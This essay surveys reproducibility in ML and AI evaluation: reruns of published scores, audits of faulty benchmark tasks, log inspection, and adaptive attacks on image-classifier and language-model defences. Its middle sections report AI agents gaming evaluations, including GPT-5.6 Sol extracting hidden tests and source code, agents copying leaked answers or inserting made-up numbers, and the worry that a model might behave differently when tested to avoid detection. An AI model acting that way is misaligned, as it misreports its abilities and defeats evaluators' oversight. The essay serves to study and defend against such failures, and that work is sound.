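Many attempts at reproduction fail before they produce a score to compare. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) collected 744 papers using machine learning published at four leading computer-security conferences between 2013 and 2022. Only 298 (40%) came with code. The team tried to run the code for each of these, allowing up to an hour for set-up and debugging and up to ten hours for training a model. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published one.

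Olszewski and colleagues could not get the code to run in 56% of cases. Another 20% ran and gave the published results, which is only about 8% of all 744 papers. A further 4% ran and gave different results. The rest ran but lacked settings, files or usable output. One program meant to show a performance gain printed only "DONE!" They put this last group at 18%, but their counts for the individual conferences imply about 22%. This probably explains why they give the share that ran as 44% in one place and 42% in another. Someone with more than an hour to spend would have got some of the broken artifacts working.

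Conferences have tried to improve reproducibility through artifact review, in which a committee runs the authors' code and awards badges such as the ACM's. Olszewski and colleagues compared how often authors released code before and after 2020, when the first of the four conferences introduced a committee, and found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.068). This is weak evidence against an effect, because the p-value is not far above the usual threshold of 0.05 and the other three conferences had no committee during the period. They also noticed that reviewed artifacts ran more often, but had too few to test this. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Rani, 2026) therefore overstates the evidence when it cites Olszewski and colleagues as having shown that artifact review improves reproducibility.

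*Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, covered 2,009 papers from four other conferences. Only 10% of the papers came with code that the team could run. Two of the conferences, ACSAC and WiSec, had introduced artifact review in 2017. At ACSAC, reviewed artifacts were more likely to run than unreviewed ones, with an estimated difference of 7 to 54 percentage points. At WiSec, the estimate ranged from 18 points less likely to 27 points more likely. ACSAC's reviewers spend a month corresponding with authors and let them fix problems, which may explain its better result. But review was voluntary, and authors whose code already worked were probably more willing to submit it.

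A badge also becomes less informative as it ages. In the follow-up, about two-thirds of the 22 artifacts with a badge for reproduced results still ran, some after small repairs, while 24% did not run and the rest needed special hardware or software. Angermeir and colleagues looked at papers whose artifacts had earned a "Reusable" badge about a year earlier and found that about half did not meet the badge's requirements, though some may never have met them. Common causes in these studies include missing files, private data and software packages that have changed since the review. A badge is therefore evidence that somebody examined the artifact at the time, but it doesn't guarantee that a new attempt will succeed.

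### Missing detail or inflated numbers

The evidence suggests that when nobody can reproduce a result, the cause is more often missing detail than exaggeration. In the 2023 study by Olszewski and colleagues, 59 artifacts ran and matched the paper, 11 ran and did not match, and 166 never ran. But authors with something to hide may be less likely to release working code, so these counts are weak evidence about the 60% of papers that came with no code. Olszewski and colleagues also did not check whether the code was correct, and a rerun will repeat any mistake in the original grader, such as counting a failed exploit as a success.

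Results from software engineering are less encouraging. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) tested 100 artifacts from a leading conference and got 40 to run completely. Of these, about 14 (35%) matched the original results and about 12 (30%) gave different ones. Some of the differences may come from newer software or chance, but they show that code that runs doesn't always reproduce a paper's results.

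If reruns fail mainly because materials are missing, supplying them should help. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) tried to reproduce 22 highly cited AI studies. It at least partly reproduced 86% of those that shared both code and data but only 33% of those that shared data alone (probably six of seven and five of 15). Careful researchers may be more likely to share code, so sharing may not be the cause of the difference. *ReproBridge* (2026) provides more direct evidence. AI agents repaired artifacts by tidying the code and adding set-up files, launch scripts and a guide, and other agents then tried to reproduce the results. Each of the four models tested averaged a success rate above 90% with the repaired artifacts, and removing the code or the set-up files reduced success the most. The researchers measured success against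 scores they had already verified, so the experiment cannot show how often published scores are wrong.

The largest test of the scores that AI developers publish about their own models is by Gupta and colleagues. They ran 38 models on four benchmarks, five times each, and could compare 66 results with published figures. The published score fell within the 95% interval of their own results in 44 cases, below it in 17, and above it in five. They used one basic harness but adapted parts of it to each family of models. For example, they told Claude models to aim for at least 50 tool calls, but gave Gemini and Grok models a vaguer instruction because those models often responded to the original one with empty calls.

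Gupta and colleagues fell short of the published score in four of 11 comparisons on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, but in only one of the other 55. SWE-Bench Pro's public task files contain later versions of the code, where a model can look up the answer, and they found that this leak could raise scores by up to 6.9%. The pattern suggests that the leak inflated some published scores, perhaps without the developers knowing, though one would need the developers' logs to confirm it. The other 61 results show that the published scores are attainable, but not that they are typical of what users will get, because both the developers and Gupta and colleagues had tuned their harnesses to the models. On one of the four benchmarks, some published scores came from an outside leaderboard rather than from the developers.

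Epoch AI made a simpler comparison using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It selected one model from each of eight developers and compared each model's published score with its own result. None of the differences was statistically significant. The largest were for Llama 4 Maverick, whose published score was 2.8 points higher than Epoch AI's, and Mistral Large, whose published score, from a third party, was 2.7 points lower.

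Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration is probably rare, and its data rule out large exaggeration for most of these models. But its standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so each test could reliably detect only gaps of at least roughly four to six points. Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average gap across the seven was 1.1 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that average is about 1 point, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The sample is also too small to rule out slight exaggeration. The finding may not apply to tests of agents, because multiple-choice questions require no tools and leave far less room for differences between harnesses.

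These findings suggest that when a rerun falls short of the published result, missing detail in the report is the better first guess. This guess is safest for well-known capability benchmarks, because developers expect others to check those scores. There is much less evidence about safety results, which outsiders can seldom rerun.

### What reruns cost and who can pay

The fees for using a model are often modest. The SWE-bench team's run of GPT-5 mini cost $18. Angermeir and colleagues spent about $590 in total on the five studies they could run, with each repetition costing between $1 and $30. Because they had limited spending to $500 per study, they tested only part of the most expensive one and stopped after 15 repetitions instead of 30. Another experiment they mention could cost up to $600 each time.

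More precise results cost more to obtain. To distinguish two scores near 60% that are only 2 points apart, an evaluator who cannot compare the results task by task needs about 4,600 tasks per run, nine times as many as SWE-bench Verified contains. Repeating the same tasks takes less effort than writing new ones, but it reduces only the random variation between runs. The five repetitions by Gupta and colleagues added up to about 154,000 attempts. At GPT-5 mini's cost of 3.6 cents per task, these would cost about $5,500, and many of the models they tested are much more expensive to run. A large company can easily afford this, but it would use up much of a small academic budget.

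Labour can cost more than computing. The 2023 study by Olszewski and colleagues took about eight person-years, or roughly two and a half working days for each of the 744 papers, and more than 10,000 hours of computation. AI agents may reduce the labour. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that set up 28% of the artifacts that people had managed to run. The repaired artifacts in *ReproBridge* made later reproductions cheaper, but the researchers have yet to measure the full cost of making and maintaining them.

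Individuals can check small downloadable models. Mavrin, the sole author of his paper, ran gpt-oss-20b with settings that need only one graphics processor per copy. Repeated tests of the most capable commercial models are more realistic for companies, government institutes and well-funded non-profits. Developers could make reruns cheaper for everyone by releasing the harness and the outcome of each task, which they already have and outsiders must otherwise pay to reconstruct. Outsiders cannot rerun an evaluation at any price once the developer has withdrawn the model, a problem that Angermeir and colleagues met in at least four of their 18 studies.

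## Inspecting the logs and the test questions

If someone has kept the log of a run, others can read it even after the developer withdraws the model, and they may find errors that a perfect rerun would repeat. One such error affected tau-Bench Airline, which tests whether an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) can handle an airline's customer service. Its official code includes an agent that first shows the model some worked examples. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $1,000 running this agent with several models before learning from the logs that some of the examples came from the test. They discarded the results.

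### From a question to a corrected score

Kirgis and colleagues set out four principles for log analysis. Evaluators first decide whether they are checking the score, its relevance to real use, or the safety of what the agent did. This determines which errors they can tolerate. Someone looking for agents that delete databases must not miss a real case, but can tolerate false alarms because such events are rare and a person can quickly check each flagged case. Someone measuring how often a behaviour leads to success has to limit both kinds of error.

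The second principle is to confirm that the logs contain the information needed to answer the question. To decide whether an agent cheated, a reader needs all the instructions the agent received, because an action allowed in one task may be forbidden in another. The third is to write a rubric, a step-by-step procedure for labelling a log. Evaluators start with a broad question, read some logs, narrow the question to specific conditions, and then have people check the labels on logs that weren't used to write the rubric. Finally, evaluators compare the labels with the outcomes. If nearly all the cheating happened in attempts that failed anyway, it did not inflate the score.

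Agent logs are long, so evaluators usually have a language model apply the rubric. Suppose 30 of 10,000 logs contain a success due to cheating, and the model catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 27 real cases and about 100 logs without cheating. Removing every flagged success would distort the score more than leaving the cheating in. A person who reads the roughly 127 flagged logs can correct the score for all but three cases of cheating. Finding those three would mean reading most of the nearly 9,900 other logs, so published counts of cheating are usually lower bounds.

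### Half of an airline test

Kirgis and colleagues applied their principles to 13 models on the 50 tasks of tau-Bench Airline, using a simple agent without worked examples. In each task, another model plays a customer, and the agent has to look up bookings, make changes and follow the airline's written policy. The score is pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeded in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is C(c, 5)/C(n, 5), the share of all sets of five attempts that contain only successes. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has a pass^5 of only 33%.

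To find faulty tasks, Kirgis and colleagues looked for ones that agents almost never passed and that more capable agents failed relatively more often. They used these tasks to write a rubric, which GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied to the logs of failed attempts, using the airline's policy and the answer key. The researchers then checked all 50 tasks themselves and judged 25 to be faulty. The answer key conflicted with the policy in nine, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the other eight had database or grading errors, such as an upgrade tool that changed the price of a booking but not the cabin.

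Without these tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. That is a change from 10.4 of 50 tasks to 10 of 25, so the removed tasks had added almost nothing to the agents' score. Removing broken tasks would have this effect, but so would removing the hardest fair ones. The rubric also covered only failed attempts, so any undeserved passes would have gone undetected and the corrected score may be somewhat too high.

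The best evidence that the faults are real is an earlier review by Amazon researchers, which Kirgis and colleagues found only after finishing their own. It flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which Kirgis and colleagues also flagged. Two random selections of this size would share about 12.

The models were less reliable at identifying faulty tasks. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and wrongly flagged nine. Requiring both models to agree would not have prevented all the false flags, because both flagged the same 29 tasks, at least six of which were sound.

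Kirgis and colleagues also used the logs to check whether the scores predict real performance. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise comparison, but the difference would matter to an airline choosing between the two models.

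### Scores that are too high and too low

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a tool to search its old logs for cheating. CAISI gives several models each log, the original score and the intended solution. Each model rates its confidence that cheating occurred from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports cases with an average of at least 5. According to CAISI, at least 0.3% of logs contained a success due to cheating on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges in which the agent has to find a hidden string. The figure for SWE-bench Verified was at least 0.1%, and rates this low barely affect a score. The agents had found Cybench answers on the internet, and on SWE-bench Verified they had looked up or installed newer versions of the code they were supposed to fix.

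It can matter much more when the answers are easy to find. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reports that when the evaluation company Scale AI blocked models' access to Hugging Face, a website that hosted many of the benchmarks they were taking, performance fell by about 15%. Some of that drop may have come from losing access to legitimate information on the site.

Other faults make models look worse than they are. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers and so understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%. Researchers also raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% by installing missing software packages.

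A model may also refuse a task it can do. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, Wynne and Ududec (2025) describe refusals and faulty tool use as quality problems in safety evaluations at the UK's AI Security Institute. On one cybersecurity test, some models refused outright and others stopped working on the task, and the grader counted both as failures. Without reading the logs, the researchers might have concluded that the models lacked a skill that an attacker could still use by getting around the refusal.

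Evaluators need to examine successes and failures with equal care. A developer that investigates only surprisingly low scores will correct errors that lowered its model's scores and miss errors that raised them, even if every correction is justified.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues wanted to make this kind of inspection routine. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service, using a common harness that recorded every call to a model. The project took 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000. They released all the logs, which contain about 2.5 billion tokens, so other researchers can look for problems the original team did not think of. They ran most evaluations only once because repeating them would have cost too much, so small differences between scores mean little.

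GPT-5 then checked 1,634 of the logs, from three of the benchmarks, for shortcuts, broken instructions, tool errors and obstacles in the test environment. In eight cases, agents doing web research came across the benchmark's answers online. Kapoor and colleagues describe three of these cases, and in two of them the agent carried on with the task instead of using the answer. On CORE-Bench, some agents guessed a paper's results without running its code, and one inserted made-up numbers into a script.

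In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. These failures are weak evidence that the model couldn't do the task, although Kapoor and colleagues point out that the agent might have made another mistake even without the obstacle.

Reading the logs also helps evaluators tell harmless failures from harmful ones. A web agent scores zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a user's credit card details. In the simulated airline, the agent with the leaked test examples charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. The leak invalidated the scores, but the log is still good evidence that the model could make such a mistake even with extra help.

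People read 116 of the logs that GPT-5 had flagged and found that between 87% and 100% of the flags were correct, depending on the benchmark. The researchers did not measure how many cases GPT-5 had missed, which would have required reading many long logs that it had not flagged.

### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, but cheating was common enough to ruin the measurement. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it by giving models more than 100 software tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains.

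METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

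| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The longest tasks have the most influence on the estimated task length at which the model's success rate falls to half. If cheating counts as success, the model rarely fails even these tasks, and METR has to extrapolate far beyond the longest task it set. If METR leaves the cheating out, it has no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

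Each method also assumes something about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting the attempts where it cheated as failures gives it no credit for tasks it could have solved honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Leaving those attempts out assumes the tasks were no harder for the model than others of similar length, so 71 hours is too high if it cheated mainly when it was stuck.

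Kirgis and colleagues argue against counting every win regardless of how the agent got it, as the highest figure does, because a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. Their argument is convincing for programming, because a customer's project will not have a hidden answer key to extract. In a test of hacking ability, though, finding an unexpected way in may be part of the skill being measured.

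METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, but it based this on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Reading the logs showed that the measurement had failed but did not provide a better one. METR had a standard rule for cheating, which gives less reason to suspect that it chose whichever number it preferred. It could get a better estimate by closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks, if the model did not find new loopholes.

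### Auditing the questions

An agent can also fail because the question or its grader is faulty. SWE-bench Verified was supposed to solve this problem, since three developers had reviewed each of its 500 tasks before OpenAI released it in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, covering the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found.

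OpenAI judged 82 of these tasks (59.4%) to be flawed. In 49 of them, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. For example, one test imports a function called get_annotation, which isn't in the bug report, so an equally good fix that uses a different name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. One bug report covered a single fault, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. The remaining seven had other problems.

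OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks had no faults, the overall rate would be 16.4%. o3 passed those tasks reliably, so their tests are unlikely to reject every reasonable fix. The tests could still accept bad fixes, which an audit of failures would not find.

OpenAI described the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or person. Yet Gupta and colleagues later measured an average score of 96.6% for Claude Opus 5, or 17 failures in 500 tasks. Even if all 17 failures were among the 82 flawed tasks, the model would still have passed the other 65. It may have guessed the required details from each project's conventions, or remembered the original fixes from its training data. OpenAI's reviewers may also have been too quick to call a task nearly impossible.

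OpenAI found evidence that models have memorized some of the fixes. One task requires a parameter called edit_only, which the bug report does not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning text included the detail that the project had introduced it around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced a fix or the wording of a task, sometimes almost exactly. Google's model did this when given only a task's identification code. These results show contamination, meaning that test questions or answers were in the training data, but they do not measure how many points it adds to a score.

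OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which it audited only afterwards. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracts the recommendation and estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. An automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, which identified 249 (34.1%).

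The true rate could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. It could also be lower, because the engineers saw only suspect tasks and could consult the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have shown how often they call an ordinary task broken.

The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the entire set, which found that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's estimate also includes tasks whose tests are so lax that an incomplete fix can pass. Without the tasks where lax tests were the main fault, OpenAI's two figures fall to about 23% and 25%, close to the top of the other audit's range. This rough agreement makes it unlikely that OpenAI's selection method produced most of the faults it found.

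Strict tests lower SWE-bench Pro scores, while lax tests and leaked answers raise them, and the balance differs between models, so adding 30% to a published score would not correct it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Gupta and colleagues measured the same leak. To correct a model's score, an evaluator would need that model's logs and a list of the faulty tasks.

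### When the logs are not enough

Even an honest evaluator's logs may be incomplete. The benchmark, the harness and the model's provider can each add instructions, so it may be hard to reconstruct everything the agent saw. Some agents stop without an error message when they exceed a provider's usage limit, and the harness records the task as answered wrongly. The same model name can also refer to different versions. Kapoor and colleagues found that one provider had started serving a newer version of DeepSeek R1 under the old name. METR had access to the model's raw reasoning when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider who has only the actions and final answers will find it harder to tell a shortcut from an honest mistake.

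A developer could also release only the logs of its best run. It may have legitimate reasons to withhold logs, which can contain private data, trade secrets or answers that would spoil the test. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that using models to read logs brings back some of the problems that log analysis is meant to solve. They argue that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the whole task, and that reading a few logs closely is worth more than paying for additional runs. This is plausible, but GPT-5 raised 12 false alarms on 50 airline tasks, so people still have to check the results. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute states that its staff manually review logs for all the capability results it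 publishes, and that to the best of their knowledge no model has cheated without being caught, though they would not know about cheating they had failed to recognise.

The hardest case is a model that behaves differently when it is being tested, because if it writes nothing revealing, its log may look like that of any well-behaved model. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If a later model showed far less misconduct, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ruling this out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

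## Changing the attack, the target or the test questions

Logs record only the attacks somebody tried, so a claim that no attack of a certain kind succeeds can be false even if the published test was honest, a rerun gives the same score and the logs contain no errors.

Suppose a developer tries 300 attacks and they all fail. If each has an independent chance p of succeeding, the probability that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p reaches about 1%. So the test is good evidence that attacks like these succeed less than 1% of the time. But real attackers study the system and look for attacks that the 300 missed, and the calculation doesn't cover those. To test for them, a checker has to design new attacks.

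### Attacks built for one defence

Security claims about image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" to a picture, have a long record of failing in this way. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an *adversarial example*. They usually limit how far the attacker may change each colour value, often to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. *Robust accuracy* is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly whatever the attacker does within that limit. Nobody can try every possible change, so researchers run some attacks and count the pictures that the classifier still labels correctly. This gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack can lower the count.

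*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were supposed to work against an attacker who knows everything about the classifier. Such an attacker normally calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the picture would affect the classifier's error, then changes the picture slightly in the direction that most increases the error, and repeats. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless, sometimes without their designers intending it, which stopped the usual attack but did not remove the adversarial examples.

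Athalye and colleagues completely defeated six of the seven defences with new attacks that got around this problem. The seventh still labelled 55% of pictures correctly under attack. The researchers could not weaken the claims for the other two defences, both of which train the classifier on adversarial examples. The better of these had a robust accuracy of 47%.

Rerunning a defence's original tests can miss a weakness that a different attack exposes. One defence replaced each colour value with a row of on/off digits, and its designers reported 80% robust accuracy when they combined it with training on adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues repeated the designers' attack and also got 80%, but their own attack reduced accuracy to 30%, which was lower than the same training achieved without the digits. The designers' published results already showed that the attack behind the 80% figure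 was weak. Accuracy fell to 67% on pictures prepared against a different classifier, and an attacker with full knowledge of the target should do at least as well as one without it.

Athalye and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a defence test it with an *adaptive attack*. The attacker designs this attack after the defence is complete, knows how the defence works, and is bound only by the limits stated in the security claim. Many researchers adopted the idea, but designers have little reason to persist in attacking their own work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 more defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy worked on all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

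Athalye and colleagues had also listed five signs of a useless gradient, such as a less informed attacker doing better than a more informed one. They warned that the list might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers nevertheless began to treat a defence with none of these signs as sound, and that some of these defences still appeared strong because their gradients were useless.

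### What a standard set of attacks can and cannot do

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, so researchers also wanted a minimum test that anyone could run. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn without manual tuning. For all but one of 49 published models, it measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

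In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built a public leaderboard around AutoAttack. They run the attacks themselves instead of accepting the designers' figures, and they invite others to submit stronger attacks. They exclude defences that AutoAttack cannot test reliably, including those that have no gradient or behave randomly. The designers of one model that met these conditions had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. The one attack in the set that does not use the gradient had done much better than the others, so Croce and colleagues repeated it from 30 random starting points and got 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning when it detects such a gap between its attacks.

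RobustBench is the most widely used benchmark of its kind, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), but it tests each model at only one fixed attack strength. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) warns that such tests can mistake a failed attack for real robustness. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that a simple detector catches nearly all of the images AutoAttack alters, so RobustBench's rankings may be a poor guide to systems that screen their inputs. Croce and colleagues themselves say that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use, where attackers are not limited to tiny changes.

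The 2024 defence "Ensemble everything everywhere" shows how much the results of a standard test can differ from those of an adaptive one. It adds random noise to the image and combines many internal predictions. RobustBench's rules would therefore exclude it, but its designers had tested it with AutoAttack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the model with the designers' code and ran both standard and adaptive tests on two image datasets.

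| Test | CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | CIFAR-100 (100 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Best adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The AutoAttack scores matched the designers' published results, so the reproduction succeeded, but the number it reproduced was misleading. Zhang and colleagues got the lower figures using only known techniques.

They also measured how well the original attack found weaknesses. They altered the model to guarantee that every picture had an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack on it. The attack found only 60% of these examples. A checker can run the same test before trusting any report of failed attacks, because an attack that misses planted weaknesses will probably miss real ones too.

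Attackers make mistakes as well. The first version of a paper by some of the same researchers had a bug that allowed changes up to ten times larger than the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found it. The corrected attack still succeeded, and the researchers now save each altered picture and use a separate program to check the size of the change and the label the picture receives. Anyone can quickly repeat this check.

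### Defences for language models

Adaptive testing is at least as important for language models. Their designers want to prevent jailbreaks, in which a user gets the model to answer a harmful request, and prompt injections, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document divert the model from its task. *Position* (2025), which argues that research in this area is making no progress, points out that a language model has no single, well-defined task to secure, so it is hard even to agree on what a successful defence would be.

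*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026). *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes several defences whose designers had tested them against only a few existing attacks. This limited testing seems to have continued. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of attacks on AI agents and found few adaptive tests of defences. The review included only studies with public artifacts, so the result may not hold for the whole field.

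Some defences survive adaptive attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that training image classifiers on adversarial examples still works against them, though it lowers the classifiers' accuracy on ordinary images. When skilled people with full access and enough time have tried to break a defence and failed, their failure is real evidence that it works.

### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

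Researchers often summarise tests of language models with an attack success rate, which they use to rank models or attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many of these rankings compare different quantities. Despite its name, the rate is usually the share of harmful requests that the attacker eventually gets the model to answer, not the share of attacks that succeed. It therefore depends on how many attempts the attacker makes at each request.

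If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Two evaluators could therefore report 2% and 64% for the same model and attack, one per attempt and the other per 50 attempts. A chance of just under 1% per attempt, which the developer could not rule out after 300 failed attacks, becomes about 98% over 392 attempts.

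Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a real comparison, in which a paper reported an 89% success rate for its own attack and 31% for an older one. For each request, the new attack generated 392 responses and a program picked the most promising one for grading, while the older attack generated only one. The new attack may still be better, but these two figures are not enough to establish that.

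The formula applies to each request separately, because some requests are much more likely to succeed than others. Suppose half of the requests have a 4% chance per attempt and the other half have no chance. The average is still 2%, but after 50 attempts the attacker has succeeded on only about 44% of requests, compared with 64% if every request had a 2% chance. An evaluator therefore can't convert an average single-attempt rate into a 50-attempt rate without the results for each request.

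Extra attempts may explain much of an attack's apparent skill. One large study reported that Llama 2 7B, an early Meta model, answered 31% of 160 supposedly harmful requests when the researchers asked once without using an attack. The best of 17 attacks, with about 50 attempts per request, reached 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests 50 times each and got 83%. The last two figures are not exactly comparable because the graders differed, but a fair test of a new attack would at least include repeated plain requests as a baseline.

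The grader can also create differences that don't exist. If attacks truly succeed at a rate α, and the grader recognises a share t of the successes but wrongly counts a share f of the failures, the expected reported rate is

tα + f(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two models and the grader judges 80% of each model's answers correctly, yet the reported success rates are 60% and 46%. This happens, for instance, if the grader recognises 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes for the first model, but the figures for the second are 76% and 16%. They cite a study whose graders often mistook a safe type of answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Evaluators should therefore measure the grader's errors separately for each model.

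Some of the 160 requests weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy. They found that answering would clearly violate the policy in one case, would not in two, and was debatable in seven. A model will look less safe than it is if the test counts answers to harmless requests against it.

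Comparing success rates requires knowing the number of attempts, the rule for counting a success and the outcome for each request. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define these rates ambiguously and leave their calculation out of the released code.

### Running the attack on repaired software

A checker can test whether a reported success is real by changing the target. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, did this for AI systems that reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Such a system takes the public description of a flaw, sets up the affected program and writes an exploit, a script meant to trigger the flaw. A grader, usually part of the same script, then reports whether the exploit worked. Researchers use these results as evidence of what AI agents can do as hackers.

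Chen distinguishes four levels of evidence. An artifact is *available* if others can download it and *runnable* if it completes its procedure, which 11 of 18 sampled artifacts did, one of them only after repairs. It is *signal-producing* if the run ends in a crash, a success message or some other sign of an attack. It is *confirmed* only if that sign is specific to the vulnerability in question. To confirm a case, Chen required the sign to match a description written before the run and to pass two controls:

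- *Harmless input.* The checker runs the same program with ordinary input. If the sign still appears, the exploit did not cause it.
- *Patched version.* The checker runs the exploit on a version in which the developers have fixed the flaw. If the sign still appears, it must have some other cause.

Chen applied this procedure to a published benchmark of 102 cases. In 58 of them, the vulnerability named in the script differed from the one on its folder, and at least some of these scripts actually tested the wrong flaw. Only 34 of 87 runs in the main round gave any sign of an attack, and 23 of those signs matched the description.

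The controls ruled out many of the remaining cases. The exploit still "succeeded" on the patched version in 20 of the 30 cases with a verdict, including four from a pilot round. The sign also appeared in seven of 19 tests with harmless input, or seven of 16 when counting only those where the control made sense and could be run. Only two cases passed every check. Another six matched their descriptions but had no verdict from a patched version.

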